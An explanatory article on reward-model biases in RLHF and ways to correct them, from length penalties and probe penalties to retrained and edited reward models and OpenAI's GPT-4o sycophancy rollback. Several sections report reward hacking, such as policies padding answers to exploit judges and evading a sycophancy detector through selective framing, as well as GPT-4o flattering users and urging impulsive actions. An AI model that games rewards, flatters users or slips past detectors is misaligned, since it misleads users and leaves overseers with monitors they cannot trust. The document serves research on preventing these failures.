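At a given β, the length term barely changed how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers, even though GPT-4 tends to favor long ones. The benefit was clearer when runs with answers of equal length were compared. Ordinary DPO can keep answers short with a high β, which tightens the KL limit holding the policy near its reference. Runs with a low β and a length term produced answers of the same length, but their win rates were close to 20% higher on dialogue and close to 15% higher on summaries. These runs also moved further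 from the reference policy.

In dialogue, ordinary DPO nearly doubled answer length within the first tenth of an epoch. Its win rate peaked then, but length and KL divergence kept rising. With a length penalty, the win rate rose steadily over two epochs and ended higher. Park and colleagues suggest that the ordinary run exploited the judge's preference for longer answers and then failed to learn subtler features of a good answer.

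They also found that the reward implied by DPO had little or no correlation with length on the original comparisons, but length explained 30 to 46% of the reward's variance on answers from the trained policies. Some correlation is unavoidable, because this reward is a sum over tokens and the average token in a policy's own answers increases it. Still, a developer who checked for length bias only on the preference data would have found almost none.

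### Charging only successful answers

Suppose a model tries a hard math problem four times, fails each time, and uses 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 tokens. If a per-token penalty applies to every answer, the four rewards differ only because of length. GRPO divides by their standard deviation, which cancels out the size of the penalty. Even a tiny penalty therefore produces advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, and training favors shorter failed attempts. If the penalty applies only to correct answers, all four rewards are zero and the problem has no effect on the policy.

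In the simplest version, which *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) describes, a correct answer earns 1 − γℓ and a wrong one earns 0. The price γ has to be low. At 0.0001 per token, a correct answer longer than 10,000 tokens would score below a wrong one. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) sets out a version by Arora and Zanette that avoids this problem. A correct answer earns

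1 − α · σ((ℓ − mean) / sd)

where the mean and standard deviation come from the correct answers to the same problem. Because σ lies between 0 and 1, any α below 1 keeps every correct answer ahead of every wrong one.

*ERR+* (2026) also measures length relative to other answers to the same problem, but it keeps part of the length penalty for wrong answers. Correct answers gain reward for being shorter than average and lose it for being longer, while wrong answers lose reward for being longer but gain none for being shorter. When every answer to a problem is wrong, the longer ones still score lowest, so the model still has some incentive to keep wrong answers short.

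Dividing by the standard deviation also makes the penalty for each extra token depend on how widely lengths vary. If lengths are spread evenly from 300 to 600 tokens, the standard deviation is 87. If they are spread evenly from 7,000 to 10,000, it is 866. The longest answer gets the same penalty in both ranges, but each extra token adds ten times as much in the first. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) argues that such a penalty still penalizes long answers to hard problems heavily, and proposes one that almost vanishes at that length.

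In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) found that Arora and Zanette's penalty caused more trouble on easier problems. They trained 1.5-billion-parameter models with the penalty at two different weights and tested them on AIME 2024 and the much easier MATH500.

| Training | AIME 2024 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 41.0%, 12,885 tokens | 87.2%, 5,788 tokens |
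| Standardized penalty, weight 0.01 | 41.4%, 9,544 tokens | 76.0%, 1,349 tokens |
| Standardized penalty, weight 0.2 | 41.3%, 10,412 tokens | 60.5%, 1,265 tokens |
| Multiplicative rescaling | 44.0%, 8,760 tokens | 88.7%, 2,405 tokens |

The standardized penalty preserved accuracy on the hard problems but badly reduced it on the easy ones. When a model answers an easy problem in nearly the same way every time, the standard deviation of its answer lengths becomes tiny, so the penalty treats a few extra tokens as a large excess. One model trained with this penalty was asked to rotate a complex number by 90 degrees. It wrote a single garbled line of working and gave a wrong answer.

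Applying the length penalty only to correct answers doesn't protect all of them either. When 15 of 16 answers are correct, the average reward is close to that of a typical correct answer, so the longest correct answers fall below it and training makes them less likely. Li and colleagues prove that a smaller penalty can't prevent this. If all 16 are correct, the advantages again depend only on length, so they leave such groups out of training.

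### Multiplying instead of subtracting

Learned rewards for chat have no clear line between success and failure. Li and colleagues therefore multiply the reward by a factor that shrinks with length, in a method they call Group Relative Reward Rescaling (GR³):

new reward = r / (1 + α · ℓ/ℓ̄)

With α = 0.33, an answer of average length keeps 75% of its reward and one twice as long keeps 60%. The extra length reduces the reward by about 0.15 points for an excellent answer with an original reward of 1, but by only 0.015 for a poor answer with an original reward of 0.1. The policy therefore gains little from shortening a bad answer. When rewards are always 0 or 1, the method penalizes length only in correct answers.

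Li and colleagues also tried subtracting a length penalty at several weights. At every weight, responses shortened rapidly and the task reward fell. In chat, they tested a penalty that applied only when the reward exceeded a threshold. Every threshold gave a lower reward than ordinary GRPO and made answers shorter than the base model's.

Rescaling requires non-negative rewards. A raw score of −2 becomes −1.50 at average length and −1.20 at twice that length, so a bad answer would score higher if it were longer. The result also depends on the score's arbitrary zero point. Li and colleagues avoided both problems by using the centered sigmoid that Fu and colleagues had tested. It keeps the reward between 0 and 1 and measures it against a reference response.

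They chose α in a short trial at the start of training, looking for the largest value at which an answer of average length with the highest reward in its group almost never fell below the group's mean. In a separate comparison on math problems, setting α to 1 shortened responses further but lost much of the gain in accuracy.

For the chat experiment, two versions of Qwen3, an open-weight model from Alibaba, were trained with reasoning mode switched off. A language model judges the responses in both benchmarks, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. In this experiment, only the AlpacaEval scores were corrected for length.

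| Model and training | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 66.6, 1,139 tokens | 40.1, 737 tokens |
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary GRPO | 85.8, 2,374 tokens | 33.9, 1,993 tokens |
| Qwen3-4B, GR³ | 85.9, 1,377 tokens | 44.1, 859 tokens |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 77.2, 1,171 tokens | 50.2, 778 tokens |
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary GRPO | 90.6, 2,343 tokens | 53.5, 1,670 tokens |
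| Qwen3-8B, GR³ | 92.8, 1,178 tokens | 55.8, 765 tokens |

Ordinary GRPO doubled the length of Qwen3-8B's answers on Arena-Hard, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens, and raised its score from 77.2 to 90.6. GR³ raised the score to 92.8 while keeping answers at 1,178 tokens. Most of the gain came from reinforcement learning itself, and GR³'s main benefit was avoiding the extra length. On AlpacaEval, ordinary GRPO made the smaller model worse, which suggests that much of its apparent progress on Arena-Hard came from padding.

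Both methods used the sigmoid cap, so the cap alone did not stop length from doubling. It may still have helped GR³. In chat, Li and colleagues set α to 0.00133, so doubling an average answer's length lowers the reward by at most about 0.0013. Suppose the extra length adds half a point to the raw score. For an answer 3 points above the reference, the sigmoid turns this into a gain of 0.018, far more than the penalty. At 7 points above, the gain is only 0.0004, so the extra length lowers the reward overall. This would explain why the answers first grew and then shrank as training went on.

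### Subtracting a probe's score for sycophancy

Language models often represent a concept as a direction in their internal activations. A linear probe can measure the concept by multiplying each activation by a fitted weight and adding up the results. In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) trained a sycophancy probe on the activations of a reward model scoring responses, then subtracted λ times the probe's score from the reward.

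The probe's training data included questions of opinion, on which any agreement with the user was labeled sycophantic. A probe trained only on these would penalize all agreement, including agreement that the earth is round. The training data therefore also included questions with a known answer, on which agreement was labeled sycophantic only when the user was wrong. The other two datasets covered open-ended questions and feedback on poems, and the four together had about 400 examples. The probe classified 94% of held-out examples correctly.

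To set the penalty's weight, λ, Papadatos and Freedman generated 32 comments on each of a set of poems. They chose λ so that one standard deviation of the probe's score carried a penalty of 0.75 standard deviations of reward. If the standard deviation were 2 points for rewards and 4 for probe scores, for example, λ would be 0.375. This makes the penalty large enough to matter and keeps the original reward dominant. The weight does not depend on how strongly the reward model favors flattery, unlike the smallest sufficient penalty that Shapira and colleagues derive.

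To measure sycophancy, Papadatos and Freedman asked a model to comment on poems that the user claimed to like, claimed to dislike, or gave no opinion on. GPT-4 judged which comments were more positive. Starling-LM, a chat model trained with RLHF, gave more positive feedback than in the neutral version 70% of the time when the user claimed to like the poem, and 7% of the time when the user claimed to dislike it. The sycophancy score is the difference between these two figures, in this case 63 percentage points.

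The next experiment used best-of-N sampling with up to 32 comments on each of 300 poems. Under the reward model UltraRM, the gap widened as N grew, but adding the probe penalty made it narrow instead. Under a second reward model, Starling-RM, the gap narrowed even without the penalty, and it narrowed faster with it.

The experiment shows that the penalty works on the kind of task the probe was trained on. Papadatos and Freedman did not measure whether the feedback remained useful, and they left the trade-off between control and performance to later work. Best-of-32 sampling also puts only mild pressure on the probe compared with reinforcement learning, where the policy can learn to write responses that the probe scores incorrectly.

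### A rubric weight changed by hand

In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) replaced the single learned score with a weighted sum of separate scores. They used a language model to turn Claude's constitution, which describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave, into 329 rubric items. They kept 89 that varied enough in their experiments or that they wanted to adjust. Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B each scored candidate responses on these items and ranked the responses according to the constitution. The researchers then fitted the weights that best predicted each model's rankings.

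The constitution discourages sycophancy, but the fitted weight on it was positive for Gemma. The weight was near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. A positive weight in a fit with 89 overlapping items does not prove that Gemma favored sycophancy itself, because sycophantic responses may share other qualities that the rubric captures poorly. Training on the fitted reward would still have favored those responses.

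An early version of the sycophancy item looked for signs such as praise, which would have penalized deserved compliments. In the final version, the grader removes the user's opinion from the prompt, gets a fresh reply from the same model, and compares its substance with that of the original response. The original counts as sycophantic if it has moved toward what the user wants to hear, and as "performative independence" if it has moved the other way. The penalty covers both, so the policy can't earn reward by contradicting users for show.

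The researchers subtracted these two scores from the reward with a weight of 0.5, 1 or 2 standard deviations of the original reward. They also tried an infinite weight, which keeps only the least sycophantic candidates and uses the remaining reward to choose among them. For each poem or math solution, the candidates included feedback written to justify every rating from 1 to 5. They picked the highest-scoring candidate for each prompt and fine-tuned the model on 1,000 of these, plus 250 general examples to preserve its ability to follow instructions.

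To test the result, they had the models rate the same text when the user claimed to like it and when the user claimed to dislike it. The difference between the average ratings shrank substantially in all three models as the penalty grew. It also shrank for written arguments, which they had left out of training. At the stronger penalties, it was smaller than in any of the existing models they used for comparison. Scores on a general knowledge test changed little.

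Some difference remained even under the infinite penalty. Gaebler and colleagues attribute part of it to grading errors, because a more sycophantic response can win if the grader gives it a lower sycophancy score. They suggest averaging several gradings, which would remove random errors but not mistakes the grader makes every time.

### How a policy finds the detector's errors

A detector's systematic mistakes do more harm as optimization pressure rises. Suppose agreeing with a false belief earns a response one extra point of reward, and the developer subtracts that point whenever the detector finds the agreement. If the detector misses one agreeing response in twenty, the missed responses keep their extra point.

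| κ | Agreement that the detector finds | Actual agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29% | 30% |
| 1 | 28% | 32% |
| 3 | 22% | 46% |
| 5 | 9% | 78% |

As the pressure rises, the detector finds less agreement while the actual amount more than doubles. A developer who relied on the detector to monitor training would think the correction was working better and better. A larger penalty barely helps. Even an infinite penalty leaves agreement at 76% when κ = 5, because it removes only the responses the detector can find.

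A policy can express agreement in many ways that escape detection. Shapira and colleagues point out that a response can convey a stance through selective framing. If a user thinks muscle turns into fat without exercise, a reply could explain that people who stop training often lose muscle and gain fat, but leave out that one tissue doesn't become the other. Every sentence would be true and none would endorse the belief, yet the user would probably become more convinced of it.

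A detector's design can create further gaps. For open-ended responses, Papadatos and Freedman average the activations over all tokens before applying the probe. A short endorsement therefore raises the sycophancy score less when more neutral text surrounds it, so a policy could lower its score by padding. The comparison with a fresh reply handles framing better because it measures how the substance changes when the user's opinion is removed. But a policy that rated every text 3 out of 5 would show no change. The test of Gaebler and colleagues' models would also miss this, since the ratings would be the same for users who like a text and users who dislike it.

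Gaebler and colleagues' experiment put little optimization pressure on the grader, because they chose from fixed sets of responses generated in advance. They acknowledge that training on the policy's own responses might lead to reward hacking. They also warn that the rubric doesn't directly control any behavior it leaves out, and that optimization pressure may shift to that behavior.

### The case for a visible weight

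Gaebler and colleagues argue that explicit weights are still valuable because developers can see what the reward favors and change it. Gemma's preference for sycophancy was visible in the rubric as a positive weight on a named behavior, but would not have been directly visible in an ordinary reward model. Developers can also prevent this problem in advance by requiring every undesirable behavior to have a weight of zero or less. When the researchers refitted the weights under this rule, the results were similar.

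Changing a weight also takes little work. The researchers scored every candidate once and reused those scores at each penalty strength, without collecting new preferences or retraining a reward model. If a penalty turns out to be too strong, the developer can lower or remove it. A correction spread across the parameters of a neural network is much harder to reduce or undo.

However, the weights' effects are not fully independent. In another of their experiments, raising the reward for helpfulness also made responses more harmful and shifted some models toward more liberal positions. After changing a weight, the developer also has to retrain any policy that learned from the old one, whereas under best-of-N the new weight applies from the next response.

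## Retraining or editing the reward model

A penalty offsets a reward model's bias without changing the model. A developer can instead change the reward model so that the unwanted feature no longer raises the score, by modifying the comparisons it learns from, the loss used to train it, the scores it outputs or its internal activations. Each method has to separate the bias from the real quality that tends to come with it. This works fairly well for length, though it's easy to overcorrect, but the simplest edit fails for agreement with the user.

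### Comparisons that change one thing at a time

The obvious first step is to balance the training data so that longer responses win no more often than they lose. *A Long Way to Go* found that this had mixed effects. One weakness is that balancing doesn't separate length from content, because a longer response usually also says something different.

In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) create new responses in which only length or only content changes. To change length, they add or delete filler, repeat or prune sentences, and paraphrase. To change content, they remove details or substitute other information while keeping the length about the same. They sort token counts into five bands, treat responses in the same band as equally long, and use a classifier to check that the length edits preserved the meaning.

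Suppose the reward model scores a 300-word response A above a 150-word response B. The correction then works as follows:

1. Write several versions of A at B's length, and as many versions of B at A's length, without changing what either response means.
2. Score each new version against the other original response.
3. If the ranking flips in more than half of these comparisons, treat the original preference as length bias.
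4. Add the flipped comparisons to the training data. For example, the short version of A now loses to B.
5. Add comparisons in which A beats a version of itself that is equally long but has worse content.

The two responses in each new pair are about equally long, so length can't explain which one is preferred. Kim and colleagues retrained the reward model on these pairs and found that it had less length bias and that the policy's responses were more concise.

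The weak point is the new label in step 4, where B wins because the biased reward model scored it higher once the lengths matched. Kim and colleagues assume that any preference between equally long responses reflects content, but B might have won because of its bold text, which Zhang and colleagues found many judges favor. Retraining would then strengthen the bias toward bold text while reducing the bias toward length.

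Automatic edits can also damage a response. *DynaCF* (2026), which uses edited responses to weight each comparison in training, shortens a preferred response only if it is substantially longer than the rejected one. The edit must keep at least 55% of the tokens (75% for code) and, in math and code, every number. These checks would miss an edit that reversed a sentence's meaning by deleting "not". If no edit passes, the comparison keeps its ordinary weight.

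Equally long pairs also can't teach a reward model to recognize when a user wants a long answer. *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling* therefore trains on additional examples that separate a preference for content from the length the user requested. More generally, *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) argues that methods based on edited comparisons typically lack a rigorous guarantee that they reduce the bias.

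### A second output that absorbs length

*ODIN* (2024) keeps the original comparisons and gives the reward model two outputs, or heads. One is meant to score quality (r_Q) and the other length (r_L). During training their sum has to predict the raters' choices, with w marking the preferred response and l the rejected one:

ranking loss = −log σ(r_Q(w) + r_L(w) − r_Q(l) − r_L(l))

Nothing in this loss tells the heads which job to do, so ODIN adds a second term:

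length loss = |ρ(r_Q, ℓ)| − ρ(r_L, ℓ)

Here ℓ is the response's length in tokens and ρ is the Pearson correlation across a batch, which measures how close the relationship between two quantities is to a straight line. The loss is lowest, at −1, when the length head's output correlates perfectly with length and the quality head's output doesn't correlate with it at all. A third term, |W_Q · W_L|, pushes the two heads' weight vectors toward perpendicular, so that the heads use different information from the model's activations. A quality head with all its weights at zero would satisfy both extra terms, so ODIN normalizes the weights to prevent this.

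The developer then discards the length head and trains the policy on r_Q alone. Shen and colleagues similarly used a small second model to absorb the length signal, but ODIN explicitly trains one head to track length and the other not to.

With ODIN, a rank correlation between score and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01 on held-out comparisons, while accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. Policies trained with ODIN also did better at a given length than those trained with reward clipping or a length penalty. Despite the near-zero correlation, ODIN's accuracy figures imply that it still picked the longer response more often than raters did, in about 73% of test pairs compared with 66% for raters. Without the correction, the figure was 78%. ODIN's accuracy was 82.4% where raters preferred the longer response and 45.4% where they preferred the shorter one, up from 39.3% without the correction.

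A correlation pooled over many prompts can miss this because it mixes differences between prompts with differences between responses to the same prompt, and the policy is rewarded for the latter.

### Removing a curve instead of a line

Pearson correlation also misses biases that don't follow a straight line. Suppose length adds 0.4 points over the first 100 tokens and nothing after that. If responses are spread evenly between 0 and 300 tokens, the best-fitting line rises by about 0.10 points per 100 tokens. Subtracting this line leaves about 0.30 points of bias over the first 100 tokens and introduces a bias of about 0.21 points against 300-token responses relative to 100-token ones. The corrected score has zero correlation with length, yet it favors responses of about 100 tokens over shorter and longer ones.

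Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, found that reward rose almost in proportion to response length up to about 100 tokens, then flattened, and in some cases fell slightly. Their method, FiMi-RM, learns this curve and then trains the bias out of the reward model.

They first train an ordinary reward model and deliberately leave its length bias in place. A small neural network then receives only a response's length and learns to produce an output that correlates as strongly as possible with the reward. Since it knows nothing else about the response, it can learn only the part of the reward that length predicts. In the last stage, the reward model trains on

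−log σ(r(w) − r(l)) + |ρ(r, r̂)|

where r̂ is the small network's output. The first term keeps the reward model fitting the raters' choices, and the second removes its correlation with the learned curve. As the reward model changes, so does the curve, so the two models take turns, training for eight steps each.

The table shows how often the reward model agreed with raters on held-out comparisons from Anthropic's data on helpful and harmless responses.

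| Reward model | All pairs | Raters preferred the longer response | Raters preferred the shorter response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | 70.1% | 80.7% | 56.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, FiMi-RM | 69.8% | 73.6% | 65.7% |
| Gemma2-9B, ordinary | 66.4% | 80.9% | 47.6% |
| Gemma2-9B, FiMi-RM | 67.3% | 69.1% | 66.4% |

Zhao and colleagues argue that the drop in the middle column is not a loss of judgment. That column covers the pairs where raters preferred the longer response, which make up 58% of the test set, and a model that always picked the longer response would score 100% on them. For Qwen, the figures imply that FiMi-RM picked the longer response about 57% of the time, close to the raters' 58%, compared with 65% before the correction.

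The policies improved too. When the Qwen reward model chose the best of eight responses, average response length fell from 148 to 125 tokens and the length-corrected win rate rose from 68.3% to 72.6%. When the reward model relabeled comparisons for DPO instead, response length fell from 254 to 174 tokens and the win rate rose from 58.6% to 62.2%.

Even a precisely fitted curve includes any real link between length and quality, so the last stage removes that link too. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that people often prefer detailed explanations and sometimes ask for them.

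### Calibrating the scores afterwards

Retraining requires access to the reward model's parameters and data. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, need only a batch of scored responses. They treat each score as a true reward plus a bias that depends on length alone, and estimate the bias from the average score of responses with similar lengths. The corrected gap between two responses is

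r(y₁) − r(y₂) − (r̄(ℓ₁) − r̄(ℓ₂))

where r̄(ℓ) is the average score around length ℓ. Suppose responses of about 150 words average 2.0 points and those of about 300 words average 2.8. A long response with 3.1 points beats a short one with 2.6 before calibration. Subtracting the 0.8-point difference between the averages turns the long response's lead of 0.5 into a deficit of 0.3.

A plain average depends heavily on how wide a range of lengths it covers, so the preferred version fits a line to the responses around each length. The fit gives more weight to responses of similar length and less to outliers. Calibrating 300,000 scores takes 30 seconds on one processor, and a few hundred scores are enough to estimate the bias.

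The calculation assumes that responses of different lengths are equally good on average. If the 300-word responses in the example were actually better by 0.5 points on average, only 0.3 of the 0.8-point difference would be bias, and the long response should still win by 0.2 points.

Huang and colleagues tested 33 reward models on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model picks the better of two responses. The most successful version, which applied a length penalty before calibrating, raised the average score by 3.11 points, and no model lost more than about one point. That suggests the method usually removed more bias than quality, at least on this benchmark. Calibrating for the number of headers, lists and bold passages instead of length raised the average by 1.86 points. Labeling DPO data with the calibrated scores instead of the original ones raised length-corrected win rates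 by about 9.5 points for Llama 3 8B and 7 points for Gemma 2 9B.

However, the local averages pool responses to different prompts. Fein and colleagues later found that the calibration works less well for best-of-N, where every candidate answers the same prompt.

### Taking a direction out of the activations

Fein and colleagues edit the reward model's activations, using the same kind of linear probe as Papadatos and Freedman's sycophancy penalty. Let h be the activations in the final layer at the last token of a response. To find the direction for a feature, they average h over examples with the feature, subtract the average over examples without it, and scale the result to length one. With p as this direction, the edit is

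h_new = h − α · (p · h) · p

Setting α = 1 removes the entire component of h along p. To correct several biases at once, the method first makes their directions perpendicular to each other so that any shared part isn't subtracted twice.

If the reward model computes its score as a weighted sum w · h, as most do, the edited score is

w · h − α · (p · h) · (w · p)

The edit is therefore equivalent to a penalty whose detector is p · h and whose weight, w · p, comes from the reward model. If the reward model favors length, w · p is positive and the edit lowers the scores of long responses relative to short ones, whereas if it penalizes length, w · p is negative and the edit raises them. So the developer doesn't need to know the direction of the bias in advance.

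The experiments covered five open reward models. Three are from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, including the one that led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. The other two are a recent model from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI) and an older one based on DeBERTa, a small language model.

### Correct answers that lose for being long

For the length test, each reward model chose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a grade-school math problem. The correct solution was either concise or a padded rewrite almost three times as long. The incorrect one was about as long as the concise version. The table shows how often each model chose the correct solution.

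| Reward model | Concise, before edit | Padded, before edit | Concise, after edit | Padded, after edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 45.8% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 78.9% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 84.5% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 81.9% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 75.3% | 69.8% |

The DeBERTa reward model has a length bias. It couldn't distinguish correct from incorrect solutions when they were similar in length, and its 83.7% accuracy on padded solutions came from their length alone. Removing the bias reduced its accuracy to chance.

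The four newer models have the opposite bias. AllenAI's did little better than chance when the correct solution was padded. The deduction for padding was often larger than the reward for being correct, though it is reasonable to score a padded solution somewhat below a concise one. The edit closed most of the gap for three of these models and had little effect on Skywork-Llama-8B.

Fein and colleagues suggest that curating the training data against long responses caused this reversal. They did not train the same model with and without the curation, so the explanation is plausible but unproven. If the comparisons a developer adds mostly show a concise response beating a wordy one, brevity predicts the winner, and the reward model learns to favor brevity as it once learned to favor length. Pairs of equal length, like those of Kim and colleagues, avoid this.

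Bu, Huo and colleagues argue in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* that earlier corrections made reward models less accurate because they ignored people's legitimate preferences about length, which vary by prompt.

A developer could easily miss the reversal, because Skywork-Llama-8B's scores still rose with length across the varied responses in RewardBench 2 (rank correlation 0.27). A developer who saw only that figure might strengthen the correction against length, when the math test indicates that it should be weaker. Longer responses in a general benchmark may be better on average, so the correlation doesn't show how the reward model's scores change when only length changes.

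### Correct answers that lose for hedging

Reward models also penalize expressions of uncertainty. Fein and colleagues took multiple-choice questions from four benchmarks and began some answers with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". A hedged correct answer should still score higher than a wrong one, but hedging lowered the correct answer's win rate by 22.6 percentage points on average, with drops of 9.4 to 30.6 points in individual models. The reward models also scored confident wrong answers higher than hedged wrong answers in almost every test, so training a policy on these scores would encourage it to sound confident.

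Removing the uncertainty direction brought the average loss from hedging to between −3.6 and 1.8 points, but it overcorrected in Skywork-Llama-8B. By the researchers' standard, a reward model that can answer a question should score the correct answer higher without a hedge. Before the edit, Skywork-Llama-8B always did this on the math questions it could answer. Afterward, it scored the hedged version higher about 40% of the time.

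This is why the strength of the edit, α, matters. In another test, each answer came with a confidence rating of low, medium or high. Fein and colleagues checked whether the reward model favored high ratings on questions it could answer and low ratings on the others. The table shows the correlation between the ratings it favored and its ability to answer, so higher is better.

| Reward model | No edit | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
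|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |

The full edit doubled the correlation for Skywork-Qwen-8B but removed most of it for the two Llama models, which were better calibrated before the edit. In the Llama models, the direction for stated confidence apparently carried information about whether the answer was right. A developer therefore has to tune α for each reward model, much like the weight of a penalty.

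The same method gave uneven results for position bias, where a reward model favors an option because of its place in a list. On math questions, the standard deviation of DeBERTa's accuracy across the four positions fell from 27.7 points to 4.3. For Skywork-Llama-8B it stayed at about 7.6.

### What the edits cost and what they gain

Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3% with the length, position and uncertainty edits combined. Fein and colleagues conclude that the edits do no significant harm, but their statistical test was lenient. It allowed for a loss of up to 5 points, about the gap between the first and fifth models on the leaderboard. AllenAI's model lost 1.9 points from the length edit alone.

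An edit can also change the scale of the scores. In one Skywork model, the uncertainty edit shrank the average gap between good and bad responses from 20.2 points to 5.2. If β stays the same, the optimization pressure on that gap falls to about a quarter of its previous level. A developer who compared policies trained before and after the edit could mistake the weaker pressure for a successful correction.

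For best-of-N, a small Llama model generated 64 responses to each prompt and the reward models picked the best. On held-out math problems, the length edit cut the average size of the within-problem correlation between score and length from 0.076 to 0.007. Accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. Almost all of the gain came from DeBERTa, which improved by 3.6 points, while the other four models changed by 0.2 points or less.

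On AlpacaEval's open-ended prompts, the average correlation fell from 0.10 to 0.04. With length taken into account, a judge preferred the edited model's picks for four of the five reward models, with win rates of 51.5% to 54.4%. For AllenAI's model, the edited version won only 46.2%. The probe may be part of the reason. For open-ended answers, Fein and colleagues built it by contrasting the longest and shortest responses to each prompt. Those responses presumably also differ in content, so the edit may have removed some information about content too.

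### Why agreement resists the same edit

To measure sycophancy, Fein and colleagues added a suggestion to the user's question, such as "I think the answer is" followed by one of the options. They counted only questions that the reward model got right without a suggestion.

| Reward model | Agrees when the user is wrong | Agrees when the user is right |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
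| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |

Ideally the first column would show 0% and the second 100%. Even the best model abandoned a correct answer almost a quarter of the time because a user suggested another.

The researchers then removed the direction that separates agreeing answers from disagreeing ones. On BIG-bench, a varied set of reasoning tasks, this cut Skywork-Qwen-8B's agreement with wrong suggestions from 36.5% to 16.0%. But the edit also cut its agreement with correct suggestions, in cases where the model would otherwise have picked a wrong answer, from 57.0% to 16.8%. AllenAI's model did worse still on math questions, where agreement with wrong suggestions rose from 75.6% to 88.7% and agreement with correct ones fell from 96.3% to 27.6%.

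A simple model of the scores shows why an edit that reduces sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user who is wrong, also tends to reduce agreement with a user who is right. Suppose agreeing with the user adds 2.5 points to an answer's score. If the reward model otherwise scores the right answer 2 points higher and the user suggests a wrong one, the wrong answer wins by 0.5. Without the bonus, the right answer wins by 2. Now suppose the reward model otherwise scores a wrong answer 1 point higher and the user suggests the right one. The right answer wins by 1.5 points with the bonus but loses by 1 without it. The edit removes the bonus in both cases because its detector measures only agreement, not whether the user is wrong.

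A better probe would separate harmful agreement from helpful agreement, but it would be hard to build from the activations. Fein and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell the two apart and measured its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random example of one kind above a random example of the other (0.5 is chance). The AUC was only 0.49 to 0.77 before any edit. For padded and concise solutions, it was above 0.99 in all four newer models, and removing one direction lowered it to between 0.51 and 0.77.

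Papadatos and Freedman's probe seemed to do much better, but some of its examples were questions of opinion, where it only had to detect agreement. The test in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) is also easier than the real problem. It inserts the phrase "Yes, you are right." into up to about 40% of the training responses and checks whether the reward model learns to rely on it. A method that can ignore a fixed phrase may still miss implied agreement.

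Fein and colleagues found the same resistance in a bias toward the style of particular language models. They measured how much more probable each of 4,800 responses was under one language model than under a panel of others, then correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but all five reward models gave higher rewards to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.37. No single direction captured this bias. It might be easier to prevent the bias by building the reward from a rubric, since Gaebler and colleagues point out that such a reward has less capacity to learn a bias from information the rubric doesn't represent.

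Removing a bias can cause bias substitution even when the bias has a clean direction, because the features that reward models rely on each give some information about quality and, as Lamparth and colleagues note, are correlated.

### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025 OpenAI had to correct sycophancy in a model the public was already using. It finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on April 25 and by April 27 had concluded that the model's behavior was unacceptable. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

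OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on a weighted set of reward signals. The GPT‑4o update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT. It also changed how memory was used and incorporated fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. An earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the mistake to focusing too much on short-term feedback.

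A sum of rewards can switch in this way from penalizing a behavior to rewarding it, even if no single reward model changes. OpenAI did not publish its weights, but suppose, for illustration, that the primary signal deducts 1 point for flattery and user ratings add 1.5. If user ratings have a weight of 20% and the primary signal 80%, flattery loses 0.5 points overall. At equal weights, it gains 0.25. A developer therefore has to test the combined reward as well as its parts.

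OpenAI had not tested specifically for sycophancy before release. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, a decision it later called wrong. The trial users' approval was weak evidence in this case, because people who enjoy flattery will approve of a model that flatters them.

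Late on Sunday, April 27, OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. This kind of change can take effect quickly because it requires no training, and OpenAI says that it mitigated much of the harm. But it did not alter the model's parameters, so whatever training had done to make flattery more likely remained. On Monday the company began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. The rollback replaced the updated parameters, which removed the new behavior along with any improvements in the update. Correcting the reward would have been slower because it required training a new policy.

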